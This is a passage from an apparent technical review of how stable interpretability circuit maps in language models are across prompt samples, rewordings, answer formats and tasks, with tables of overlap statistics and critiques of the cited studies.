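Méloux and colleagues then extracted circuits with EAP-IG on IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement, in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and the instruction-tuned version of that Llama model. To estimate the effect of sampling, they made 100 bootstrap datasets for each combination by drawing prompts from the original dataset with replacement, so that some prompts repeat and others drop out. In a second test they used new datasets of the same kind. The table gives the mean Jaccard index over pairs of circuits, and the circuit error, which is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's:

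| Task | Model | Jaccard, bootstrap | Jaccard, new datasets | Error, bootstrap | Error, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
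| Subject–verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Subject–verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Subject–verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

The averages are 0.56 for the bootstrap and 0.79 for new datasets. Both include the 1.00 in the last row, which gives almost no information because the agreement circuit in GPT-2 small had a single edge under almost every setting that Méloux and colleagues tried. The score shows only that the same edge came first each time. Without that row, the averages are 0.50 and 0.76.

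The other circuits are small too. The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small has about 20 edges under most settings, and at that size an index of 0.67 means two circuits share about 16 edges. In the instruction-tuned Llama, the IOI circuits have 3 to 12 edges, and two seven-edge circuits with an index of 0.34 share three or four. The index for individual pairs varies a lot around these averages. For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, its standard deviation across pairs was 0.33, almost as large as the mean of 0.39.

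Méloux and colleagues conclude from the lower overlap in the Llama models that circuit discovery gets harder as models grow. But the overlap may also be lower because many of the circuits don't work. In the two Llama models, the bootstrap circuits for IOI disagree with the full model on about two-thirds of prompts, and the agreement circuits disagree with it on at least three-quarters. A procedure that fails to find a working circuit may well return different edges each time, which is weak evidence about how stable a working circuit would be. Greater-Than is better evidence for their conclusion, because the Llama circuits for that task have an error of only 0.21 and still overlap at just 0.33 to 0.42.

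New datasets also gave more stable circuits than the bootstrap, which is surprising. The average score varies about as much across bootstrap samples as across fresh samples of the same size, so the two tests should give similar overlaps. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the mechanism as a whole is more robust to shifts in the prompts than individual edges are to sampling noise, but redrawing the same prompts is unlikely to raise the error of the Llama IOI circuits from 0.15 to 0.66. The two tests probably differed in something else as well, such as the size of the datasets or circuits. If so, the gap between 0.56 and 0.79 does not measure sampling noise.

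Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable if its mean Jaccard index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Only the one-edge circuit in the table meets this standard. A fixed threshold is stricter for small circuits, since replacing one edge out of seven lowers the index to 6/8, or 0.75. The index also weights all edges equally, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a measure weighted by effect size might reveal a stable core.

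### Changing the method on the same prompts

The noise floor applies only to maps made with the same method. Méloux and colleagues held the data fixed and compared up to eight configurations, which differed in the gradient estimator, in whether they combined prompts by the sum or the median, and in the replacement value for patched edges. They measured each circuit's overlap with the most central circuit of the group. For the instruction-tuned Llama, the lowest overlaps were 0.09 on Greater-Than, 0.07 on IOI and 0.53 on subject–verb agreement. An overlap of 0.07 here means that a circuit of nine edges and one of six share a single edge.

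Some of the lowest values occur instead because one circuit contains the other. For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, one configuration returned a circuit with 448 edges, while the central circuit has seven. Their Jaccard index is 0.016, or 7/448, which is the highest possible value for circuits of these sizes, so the larger circuit must contain every edge of the smaller one.

Méloux and colleagues also varied the resampling and all the settings together, for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, and collected 330 circuits:

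| Edges in GPT-2 small | 32,491 |
|---|---|
| Selected in at least one circuit | 464 |
| Selected in at least 10% of circuits | 231 |
| Selected in at least 30% of circuits | 94 |
| Selected in over 80% of circuits | 7 |

The last row is probably a mistake, because the paper's own list of the most frequent edges has only four above 80% and seven above 70%. The most frequent edge, at 91.5%, runs from the MLP in layer 10 to the output.

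The circuits overlap more than these counts may suggest. Since 94 edges appear in at least 30% of the circuits, the average circuit must have at least 28 edges, and 330 random circuits of that size would cover about 8,000 different edges. The actual circuits cover only 464. They all draw from the same 1.4% of the model's edges but differ in which of those edges they include.

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tried to separate the effect of the prompt sample from that of the method. He ran 15,840 combinations of settings for IOI in GPT-2 small, using five random seeds that determined only which prompts were sampled. The 7,561 usable circuits this produced had a mean pairwise Jaccard index of 0.14 and a median of 0.04, compared with about 0.003 for random circuits of typical size. Differences in circuit size partly explain the low overlap. In almost a quarter of all pairs, one circuit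 has 10 edges and the other has at least 5,000, so their index can't exceed 0.002.

Mahale also summarized each circuit in a short statement of which layers dominate and how large it is. Two combinations led to different statements 73.2% of the time. This fell to 59.4% when the output measure was held fixed, but only to 73.1% when the prompt sample was. The statements are coarse, so they would miss most changes in individual edges. Still, changing the output measure can apparently alter even this broad description, while drawing different prompts from the same generator hardly does.

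### A better gradient estimate

If part of the noise floor comes from approximation error, a better estimator should lower it. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose one called CEAP, which replaces integrated gradients with a related quantity, conductance. Both methods move the input from the corrupted to the clean prompt in $K$ small steps and record the gradient of the output measure at each. For one entry of an edge's activation, with value $a^k$ and gradient $g^k$ at step $k$, the two scores are

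$$I_{\text{IG}} = (a^K - a^0)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k, \qquad I_{\text{cond}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k\,(a^{k+1} - a^k).$$

Integrated gradients multiply the activation's total movement by the average gradient. Conductance multiplies the gradient at each step by the activation's movement at that step. The two agree if the activation moves at a constant rate, but activations inside a network usually don't.

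An example from Wu and colleagues, simplified here to three steps, shows how this can reverse a ranking. One activation moves by 1/3, then 1, then 1/3, with gradients of 1, 0 and 1. The output changes by 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3, and conductance gives the same value. Integrated gradients give 5/3 × 2/3 = 10/9, because they multiply the total movement by the average gradient, including the large middle step that had no effect. A second activation moves by 1 at each step with a constant gradient of 1/3. It changes the output by 1, and both methods score it at 1. Integrated gradients therefore wrongly rank the first activation above the second, while conductance ranks them correctly. Wu and colleagues prove that conductance always ranks activations correctly when the output is a sum of separate branches. A transformer's residual stream is such a sum, but the layers that take it as input are not linear,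 so the proof doesn't cover the whole network.

They tested the method on the same three tasks in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B. From about 10,000 prompts per task, they drew four subsamples of 1,000 and extracted a circuit from each, giving six pairwise Jaccard values for every circuit size. They did this for each template separately, so differences between templates could not add noise. Both methods used 200 steps, far more than the usual five for EAP-IG, so a coarse step size can't explain the difference between them.

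CEAP's overlap was higher than EAP-IG's or about the same. Wu and colleagues plot the overlaps against circuit size and give no overall figure for the gain. In their abstract they claim a substantial reduction in variance, but this describes only some of the settings if others show no gain. CEAP also had no consistent advantage in faithfulness. It reached the same faithfulness as EAP-IG with smaller circuits for nearly all the agreement templates in GPT-2 XL, but the results for IOI and Greater-Than were inconclusive. Wu and colleagues point out that patching the excluded edges sends the activations along a different path from the one used for scoring, and the resulting errors can obscure the benefit of a better score.

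The overlap is still below 1, and a better estimator could not raise it all the way to 1. True effects vary between prompts, so two subsamples of 1,000 prompts have slightly different averages even with exact scores. Where the two methods give the same overlap, the remaining noise probably comes mostly from sampling and selection.

### More examples and other selection rules

*Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026), a study of image classifiers, shows how overlap grows with the amount of data. It looks for the circuit that a vision transformer uses to recognise one class of object. The corrupted version of each picture has the object cut out and the gap filled in. The method patches one edge at a time, without gradient approximations, and removes the edge if the output changes by less than a threshold.

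In one experiment, researchers extracted 20 circuits for each of ten image classes, each from a different random set of 8 images, then repeated this with sets of 16, 32, 64 and 128. The mean overlap between circuits for the same class rose with every increase. With 128 images it was 0.6 to 0.8, and 34.5% of the edges appeared in at least 90% of the runs. Edges that start at attention heads were the least stable. Going from 8 to 128 images reduces the sampling error of an average by a factor of four. Since the overlap was still rising at 128, the experiment doesn't show where it would level off.

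Żukowska and colleagues attribute the remaining variation to redundancy in the model, which would let several partly different circuits do the same job. Their procedure could also produce this variation without any redundancy. It tests each edge after removing others, so, as they mention, one borderline decision can change later ones.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) replaces the fixed top-k cut with a different selection rule for image classifiers. The method estimates the probability that a component enters the circuit when the data change at random, keeps the component if that probability exceeds a threshold, and otherwise abstains. Over 40 random seeds, the mean overlap was 0.973 across 100 ImageNet classes and stayed above 0.95 for every pair of runs in the ten least stable classes. This shows how much of the instability a selection rule can remove, but the seeds seem to vary the random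 changes made to one set of images, not the images themselves, so the result is not directly comparable with an overlap between fresh samples. Part of the stability also comes from leaving out components that would be selected in some samples but not in others.

### What averaging hides

The average of a circuit's feature directions can stay stable across samples of prompts even when the circuit itself changes. *CircuitSteer* (2026) gives an example from Gemma-2-2B. The method finds a circuit of sparse autoencoder features that distinguishes examples of unwanted behaviour from harmless ones, then averages the features' directions into one steering vector per layer to suppress the behaviour. With two different samples of examples, the Jaccard index of the circuits' edges was 0.77 for toxic text and 0.58 for sycophancy. The cosine similarity of the steering vectors was 0.90 for toxic text and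 0.97 for sycophancy. Cosine similarities are often high, but the less stable circuit produced the more stable vector, which suggests that the average depends little on exactly which edges enter the circuit.

The same thing can happen when researchers average scores over prompts. Suppose 40 heads can contribute to a task, each prompt uses a random 10 of them, and a head has an effect of 1 when used and 0 otherwise. Two prompts then share 10 × 10/40 = 2.5 heads on average. The union of their maps has 17.5 heads, so the Jaccard index is about 0.14.

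Each of the 40 heads has an average effect of 0.25. With 1,000 prompts, the sampling error of that average is 0.014, so all 40 averages are far above those of the heads that have no effect. Two averaged maps from separate samples, each keeping the top 40 heads, are therefore identical and have an index of 1. Even 30 prompts would identify all 40 heads more than 99% of the time. However, no single prompt uses more than a quarter of the heads in this map.

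The index also depends on the cut-off. If each averaged map includes only the top 10 heads, sampling noise determines which of the 40 heads with equal true averages are included, and the index is again about 0.14, however many prompts are used. A researcher could therefore report either perfect stability or almost none from the same data by changing the cut-off.

Real variation in GPT-2 small seems milder than in this example. A head that is active on a quarter of prompts has a coefficient of variation of 1.7, while Méloux and colleagues found about 0.5 for exact edge effects. An edge that is either on or off has a coefficient of 0.5 if it is on for 80% of prompts. If every edge in a task were on for 80% of prompts, independently of the others, two single-prompt maps would have an overlap of about 0.67. But the same coefficient could also come from edges that are always active and vary in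 strength.

Single-prompt circuits give more direct evidence. Wu and colleagues extracted one for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small and compared all pairs. The circuits fell into two groups, each corresponding to particular prompt templates. Circuits overlapped substantially with others in their group but shared almost nothing with those in the other group. In this case, most of the variation that an average would hide comes from the choice of template, and prompts that share a template mostly use similar edges.

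## Do the same units matter when a task is reworded or reformatted?

Some rewordings replace nearly every edge in a circuit, as a new template did for subject–verb agreement. Others change the map of important units only about as much as a new sample of prompts would. The amount of change depends on whether the rewording alters the phrasing of an instruction, the order of the words the model must compare, how the prompt conveys the task, or the form of the answer. It also depends on how researchers select the units, which explains some apparent contradictions between studies.

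### Rewording an instruction

Feldhus and colleagues studied models that act as judges and rate a text from 1 to 5. They scored edges with position-aware edge attribution patching, a variant of EAP that also covers the connections along which an attention head carries information between token positions. Each pair of prompts contrasts a text that deserves a high rating with one that deserves a low rating. The output measure is the expected rating,

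$$\text{EV} = \sum_{r=1}^{5} r \, P(\text{rating} = r),$$

so an edge is important if patching it shifts the average of the model's rating distribution.

They then traced new circuits on two paraphrases of each prompt. The first rewords only the instruction. For example, it turns a question about how acceptable a sentence is into a request to rate its acceptability. The second also rephrases the question and renames the labels in front of the texts, so that "Sentence:" becomes "Input:" and "Premise:" becomes "Statement A:". The tasks were to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, how similar two sentences are, and whether one sentence follows from another (entailment). This table gives the Jaccard index for the 100 highest-scoring edges:

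| Model and task | Two halves of the same data | Instruction reworded | Labels renamed too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, grammaticality | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, similarity | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, entailment | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Gemma-3-12B, grammaticality | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Gemma-3-12B, similarity | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Gemma-3-12B, entailment | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
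| Average | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.42 |

Random sets of edges overlap by less than 0.07. Feldhus and colleagues conclude that rewording the instruction changes a circuit about as much as resampling the data does. In their example, entailment in Qwen2.5-7B, the top 200 edges overlap by 74.9%, compared with a split-half ceiling of 65–70% and less than 5% for random edges.

The averages fit this conclusion, but the ceiling is probably too low. Feldhus and colleagues capped the data at 145 to 189 pairs before splitting them, so each half has fewer than 100 pairs, and the two halves contain different texts. The paraphrase test keeps the same texts and probably used larger samples, with up to 500 pairs for entailment. Both differences should push the overlap above the ceiling if the wording has no effect. The overlap is above the ceiling in two rows but 0.08 to 0.18 below it in the other four, so rewording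 the instruction seems to have a modest effect of its own in those four cases.

Renaming the labels has a larger effect. Two circuits of equal size share about 76% of their edges at an index of 0.62 and about 59% at 0.42. The lower value is within the range of 0.24 to 0.49 that Feldhus and colleagues report for circuits of two different judging tasks. They infer that part of the circuit depends on the labels. This is plausible, because the model can use information from the label tokens when it processes later tokens, but the second paraphrase also changes the question, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. Each task also had only one paraphrase of each kind, so we can't tell how much the result depends on the particular wording.

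The components (heads and MLPs) vary less than the connections between them (edges). When the labels change, the average component overlap falls only from 0.69 to 0.58. One value in the paper's table is 38.5%, for grammaticality in Gemma-3-12B with the top 50 edges, although the paper claims that component overlap stays above 45% in every case.

### Circuits from single queries

All of these circuits are averages over many prompts. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, scored edges with EAP-IG on one query at a time. For IOI in GPT-2 small, they also built a task circuit from scores averaged over 1,000 queries. They compared each query with nine others drawn at random from the same dataset. They call these paraphrases, but the names differ, so the correct answer usually does too. The comparison therefore shows how much a circuit varies between instances of a task, which differ more than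 rewordings of one sentence would.

The mean Jaccard index was around 0.3, both between query circuits and the task circuit and among the circuits from a query and its paraphrases. Two random sets of 500 edges would have an index of about 0.008. Between 30% and 50% of a query circuit's edges also appeared in the task circuit. For one query, Wu and Barez compared seven circuits of up to 500 edges: the task circuit, the query's own circuit and those from five paraphrases. All seven shared 66 edges, whereas random sets of this size would share none. This common core is only about 13% of a 500-edge circuit.

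Part of the low overlap is probably measurement error, so it doesn't show that the model uses the other 87% of edges differently on each query. Wu and Barez show that many single-query circuits don't work well even on the query they came from. With 1,000 edges, a query's own circuit recovers less than half of the model's performance on average, while the task circuit recovers about 65% over the whole dataset. In one case, the query's own circuit failed, but small circuits from some of its paraphrases reproduced the model's performance on the original query. In the comparison of seven circuits, 23 edges appeared in every circuit except the query's own. Gradient scores from a single prompt most likely miss some edges that the model uses, and running the method twice on the same prompt wouldn't reveal this because it would give the same map.

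Wu and Barez look for better circuits by scoring the edges on a query and nine paraphrases, building ten circuits, and keeping the one that is most faithful on the original query. They tried this on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Here the paraphrases were real ones, since GPT-4o reworded each question without changing its meaning.

Testing a circuit on one question requires a different faithfulness measure. The usual formula divides by the gap between the model's performance on the clean and corrupted prompts, $b - b'$, which can be tiny for a single question. In one example, the model scored −0.04 on the clean prompt and −0.16 on the corrupted one, and the circuit scored 0.10. The usual formula gives this circuit a faithfulness of about 2.2, as if it recovered more than twice the model's performance. Wu and Barez instead use

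$$\text{NDF} = 1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{b - m}{b - b'}\right|, 1\right),$$

where $m$ is the circuit's performance. It penalises deviations in either direction and can't leave the range from 0 to 1. The circuit in the example gets 0.

By this measure, the best of ten circuits with 5,000 edges (1.3% of the model's connections) averaged 0.6. With scores from the original question alone, it took about 200,000 edges to reach the same level. Choosing the best of ten raises the result even for random circuits, but the best of ten random circuits stayed near 0.2 until they had more than 50,000 edges. So edges found on one wording of a question can often reproduce the model's answer to another wording.

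Adding random noise to the original scores also produced some small, faithful circuits, although paraphrases worked better, so the experiment doesn't show that the wording itself helps. Part of the gain seems to come from trying several slightly different rankings. Averaging the scores over a question and its paraphrases was no better than using the question alone. Wu and Barez suggest that averaging lowers the rank of edges that matter only for the original wording. If they are right, the circuits differ partly because different edges matter for different wordings.

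### Name order, sentence frame and language

Circuits from Franco and colleagues are also specific to one prompt, but their method, ACC++, doesn't use a corrupted prompt. This removes one source of false differences, because a reworded clean prompt usually needs a reworded corrupted prompt as well. ACC++ asks why each attention head attends to a particular token. When a head attends from token $d$ back to token $s$, its score before normalisation is

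$$A'_{ds} = x_d^\top \Omega \, x_s = \sum_k (x_d^\top u_k)\, \sigma_k \,(v_k^\top x_s).$$

Here $x_d$ and $x_s$ are the residual stream vectors at the two tokens, and $\Omega$ is a fixed matrix that the head uses to compare them. The right-hand side is the singular value decomposition of $\Omega$. It splits the comparison into separate channels, each with one direction $u_k$ for token $d$, one direction $v_k$ for token $s$ and a weight $\sigma_k$. The method then works backwards through the model:

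1. Start with the components that directly raise the logit of the correct answer.
2. For each attention head among them, split the residual stream at the two tokens into the outputs of earlier components, and project every output onto every singular vector. Each combination of a component and a vector is a candidate signal.
3. Use integrated gradients to rank the candidates by their contribution to the attention weight. Remove them from the top of the ranking until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates become the edges into this head.
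4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the heads that sent these signals, until none are left to trace.

For IOI in GPT-2 small, this gives circuits with 85 nodes and 154 edges on average. Franco and colleagues treat each circuit as a set of pairs, each made up of an edge and its singular vector, and define the distance between two circuits as one minus their Jaccard index. This is stricter than comparing edges alone. Suppose two circuits each have 100 edges, with one singular vector per edge. If they share 80 edges, but only 40 of those have the same singular vector in both circuits, their Jaccard index is 80/120, or 0.67, for edges and 40/160, or 0.25, for pairs.

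The prompts were balanced across the two name orders and 15 sentence frames, such as ones beginning with "While" or "Then". Franco and colleagues kept only the prompts the model answered correctly, then repeatedly merged the closest circuits into clusters. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed one cluster for each name order and did not clearly group by sentence frame within those clusters. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, they formed many small clusters that followed the sentence frames. A rewording that barely changes the circuit in one model can therefore change it a lot in another.

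The same head can appear in both clusters but receive different signals in each. Franco and colleagues compared one representative circuit per name order in GPT-2 small. Many heads received similar signals in both circuits, but for head 9 in layer 9, a name mover, the signals arriving at the end of the prompt had a negative cosine similarity between the two. To interpret the signals, the researchers had a language model describe the kinds of text in which each one is strong.

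When the indirect object comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly ... Jack", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and the name mover attends to that name. When the indirect object comes first, this cue would point to the wrong person, so the name mover relies on signals whose descriptions refer more generally to parallel structure. A map of heads would include the name mover in both cases but would not show this difference. The descriptions are less certain, since only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had a description that fit their strongest contexts significantly better than random text.

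Translation changes the wording much more than a new sentence frame does. Franco and colleagues repeated the clustering with English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts in mGPT, a multilingual model. The circuits separated first by name order and then by language, so in this model, swapping two names changes the circuit more than translating the whole sentence. Languages with more similar syntax also had more similar circuits, with a correlation of 0.83 between the two distances. The correlation is weak evidence, because four languages give only six pairs, and the pairs aren't independent.

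### Instructions and examples

The same task can also be specified with an instruction prompt, which describes it ("The capital city of Japan is"), or an example prompt, which demonstrates it ("England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:"). Accuracy can differ greatly between prompts for the same task. When Llama-3.1-8B gave antonyms for the same words, its accuracy varied by up to a factor of four between prompts.

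In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for heads that both styles use. They converted each head's output into a score for every token in the vocabulary and looked at the ten highest-scoring tokens. For both prompts about Japan, the top tokens for head 25 in layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct include words like "cities". Yang and colleagues call such heads lexical task heads because these words describe the task rather than the answer.

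They listed these heads separately for each style and task, using prompts that the model answered correctly. A head qualified if, on at least 10% of those prompts, at least one of its ten words was in a prepared set of words describing the task. Over 17 tasks, the two styles shared 73% of their lexical task heads on average. If this means that 73% of each list appears in the other, the Jaccard index is about 0.57.

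This agreement is substantial, but the criterion is loose. A head can be on both lists even if it writes task words on only a tenth of the prompts in each style, so the lists are weak evidence of which heads are active on any one prompt.

Patching gives better evidence that the heads have the same function across prompt styles. Yang and colleagues took the heads' average outputs from one style and patched them into bare prompts such as "Japan:", which don't say what the task is. Outputs from instructions and from examples raised accuracy by similar amounts. Outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have this effect, even though the two tasks share some of the heads. The effect ranged from about 10% to 90% of task performance, depending on the task, so these heads are only part of the explanation.

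The two prompt styles use mostly the same heads, but how strongly the heads act depends on the prompt. Prompts that led to correct answers activated more lexical task heads and produced larger outputs from them. Scaling up the outputs corrected some of the wrong answers. In 14 of the 17 tasks, prompts with more examples had more active heads or larger outputs, and higher accuracy.

A single misleading example can also shift activation from one task's heads to another's. In one test, the model had to name the producers of products, but one example was "Hwasong-6: North Korea", which also fits the task of naming a product's country. When given the Bluesmobile, the model answered "America" instead of "Dodge". Prompts with this example activated the heads for naming producers less and the heads for naming countries more.

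### Function vectors and concept vectors

Studies of function vectors seem to contradict the finding that heads are shared between formats. A function vector summarises a task that a prompt conveys through examples. To build one, researchers average each head's output over such prompts. They then run the model on prompts whose examples have shuffled answers, replace one head's output at a time with its average, and rank the heads by how much this raises the probability of the correct answer. The function vector is the sum of the top heads' average outputs. Adding it to the model's activations on a prompt without examples can make the model perform the task.

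Yang and colleagues discuss earlier work which found that function vectors built from instruction prompts mostly rely on different attention heads than function vectors built from example prompts. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) compared open-ended and multiple-choice versions of tasks that test the same concept, such as antonyms, and found that the function vectors from the two versions were nearly orthogonal. The study also found heads that represent the concept more consistently across formats, and these are largely different from the heads behind the function vectors. The sum of these more consistent heads' outputs is called a concept vector.

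Both findings can be true, because each study selects its heads by a different criterion:

| Type of head | Reason for selection | What this favours |
|---|---|---|
| Function-vector head | Patching its output makes the correct answer more likely | Anything that produces the answer in the format tested |
| Lexical task head | Its output decodes to words that describe the task | Outputs that name the task, whatever the format |
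| Concept-vector head | Its outputs are similar for the same concept and different for different concepts, across formats | Consistency, whether or not the answer depends on the head |

The format changes also differ in whether they change the answer. Instruction and example prompts can have the same answer, such as "Tokyo", but the answer to a multiple-choice question is a letter, so the model also has to link the concept to one of the options. A head selected for its effect on that letter may help choose an option, which an open-ended question doesn't require. The function vectors could therefore differ even if the model represents the concept the same way in both formats.

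The concept heads are stable partly because the researchers selected them for stability, so finding them doesn't show that the model uses them. *Causality ≠ Invariance* tested whether it does by adding the vectors to new prompts. Function vectors worked best when the new prompts had the same format as the prompts they came from, while concept vectors carried over better to another question format or language. Heads with a format-independent code can therefore influence the answer, but they are mostly not the heads that rank highest by causal effect. Anyone who uses such a ranking to find where the model represents a concept is likely to find heads specific to one format.

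The near-zero similarity is also between sums of head outputs, so it could come from different heads or from the same heads producing different outputs. Only the first case would change a list of the important heads. Similarly, Franco and colleagues' name mover stays in the circuit while the signals it receives change.

### A rating or a yes/no answer

Feldhus and colleagues also changed the form of the answer while keeping the texts the same. In one of their examples, Gemma-3-12B was given two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake. It rated their similarity 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. For each dataset, they traced one circuit for the rating prompt and one for a prompt with fixed labels, such as "Yes" and "No". They call the shared part of the two circuits the "latent evaluator" and the rest the "task formatters".

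The proposed explanation is that the latent evaluator judges the text, and the task formatters then turn this judgment into a number or a label. The model's answers would be inconsistent because the formatting stage is unreliable, even when the judgment is stable.

The two circuits share only some of their attention heads. For grammaticality in Gemma-3-12B, 3 of 17 heads appear in both circuits, a Jaccard index of 0.18. For sentence similarity, 10 of 25 do, an index of 0.40. These counts exclude the MLPs, which make up most of the latent evaluator when it is merged across tasks. In four of the five models, the merged evaluator has at most one attention head.

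The overlap between circuits also depends on the layer. Feldhus and colleagues compared the circuit for rating sentence similarity with the circuit for a yes/no version of the same task and with the rating circuits for other tasks. In the middle layers, all the comparisons gave a similar pattern. In the last layers, the yes/no version had the lowest overlap, so changing the answer format altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

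This supports the idea of separate output stages, but the heads don't divide neatly into early ones that judge the sentence and late ones that format the answer. In the grammaticality circuit, format-specific heads appear from layer 6 onward, while the three heads shared across formats are in layers 45 to 47, at the very end of the network.

To test whether the shared components do the same job in both formats, Feldhus and colleagues recorded their activations on prompts that received a high rating. They then inserted these activations into classification prompts where the model would otherwise give a negative answer. If the components carry the judgment in a form that both formats can use, the answer should become positive. The table gives the percentage of cases in which it did:

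| Model | Grammaticality | Entailment | Similarity | Reviews | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 99 | 100 | 66 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92 | 4 | 5 | 31 | 41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 4 | – | 0 | 22 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 15 | 4 | 50 | 0 | 8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0 | 1 | 97 | 1 | 5 |

The transfer worked consistently only in Qwen2.5-7B. In the other models, it changed more than half of the answers in only two combinations of model and task. The result for one of these, grammaticality in Qwen2.5-14B, is based on just 12 cases.

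Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures to the task formatters, arguing that a formatter with three labels, as in entailment, divides the inserted signal so much that no label gets enough of it to be chosen. The number of labels can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5-7B handles entailment almost perfectly and Qwen2.5-14B fails on similarity, which has only two labels. The shared components may themselves encode the judgment differently in each format. Feldhus and colleagues consider this possible but less likely, partly because shifting the activations along a single direction in these components changes ratings across different tasks. That result shows that the direction affects ratings, but not that the components' full activity means the same thing in a yes/no prompt.

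They also tried the transfer in the other direction, from positive classification prompts into prompts that had received a low or middling rating. In 22 of 24 combinations, the model's preferred rating rose to 4 or 5 in fewer than 7% of cases. This fits their explanation, since five ratings compete, but we would also expect it if the activations were specific to the format.

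## Are the same units important across tasks and domains?

Whether the same units are important across tasks depends largely on the size of the unit. The important attention heads and MLP blocks overlap heavily, even between tasks as different as addition and science questions. The important neurons overlap much less, except between closely related tasks. This difference arises partly because a model has so few heads and blocks, and partly because of how researchers score them.

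### Six tasks at two levels of detail

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares both kinds of map on the same prompts, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Its six tasks are two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, CopyColors (questions about the colour of an object in a short passage), and the Easy and Challenge sets of ARC, a collection of science exam questions. The last three are multiple-choice, so the correct answer is an option's label.

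The researchers extracted one circuit per prompt from 1,000 prompts for each task, keeping the top 10% of units. A task's circuit $S$ consists of the units that appear in at least half of its prompt circuits $C_i$. The measure of consistency is reuse, the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit:

$$\text{Reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

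To measure specificity, they ablated a task's own circuit and recorded the loss of accuracy on that task, then subtracted the average loss from ablating each of the other five tasks' circuits. A specificity gap of zero means that the task depends on its own circuit no more than it depends, on average, on the others. They scored units with EAP-IG and with relevance patching (RelP). Both methods multiply activation differences by gradients, but RelP changes the rules for passing gradients back through the network.

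| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, zero ablation (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Specificity gap, mean ablation (points) | 1.6 | 6.9 | 36.1 | 30.7 |

Component circuits are consistent from prompt to prompt. With EAP-IG, on average, 38.5% of the components in a prompt's circuit appear in all 1,000 circuits for the task. Neuron circuits vary far more. In Gemma-2-2B, each prompt's circuit contains the top 10% of neurons, or almost 24,000, but only 173 neurons appear in at least half of the circuits for ARC Challenge.

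With EAP-IG scoring, the component circuits of two different tasks have an average Jaccard index of 0.56. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task have an index of only 0.23, so changing the scoring method changes the circuit more than changing the task does.

The near-zero specificity gap for components is weaker evidence than it looks. The average EAP-IG circuit in Gemma-2-2B contains about 22 of the model's 26 MLP blocks, and removing that many would probably ruin performance on any task. If both ablations reduce accuracy to its minimum, the gap is zero whether or not the circuits contain task-specific parts. When circuits contained only 1% of components, the addition circuit was task-specific in most of the models.

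The researchers also ablated only those components that belong to one task's circuit and not to another's. Ablating the components exclusive to addition removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For each of the other five tasks, ablating the exclusive components harmed other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more. Addition therefore has some components of its own, but the researchers found no comparable set for the other five tasks with this test.

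### Why coarse units overlap more

Suppose two tasks each depend on 100 neurons scattered at random over 26 MLP blocks, with no neuron in common. The probability that a given block contains at least one of a task's neurons is $1-(25/26)^{100}$, or 98%. Nearly every block therefore matters for both tasks, and the two sets of important blocks have an overlap of about 0.96 even though the tasks share no neurons.

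The usual formula for chance overlap misses this effect. A stricter comparison keeps the number of heads and the number of MLP blocks in each circuit and draws both at random. These are rough averages for EAP-IG, calculated from the circuit sizes and compositions in the paper's appendix:

| Model | Components per circuit | MLP blocks among them | Shared by two tasks | Expected in random circuits |
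|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 23 | 22 of 26 | 20 | 18 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58 | 20 of 28 | 30 | 16 |
| Qwen3-4B | 98 | 33 of 36 | 59 | 33 |

The tasks share components, but by a smaller margin than the raw overlap suggests, because the scoring method tends to select MLP blocks. This tendency explains almost all of the overlap in Gemma. Two tasks share about 14 more components than it predicts in Llama, and about 26 more in Qwen. At least ten of the 30 shared components in Llama must be heads, since its average circuit has only 20 MLP blocks, whereas random circuits would share about two heads.

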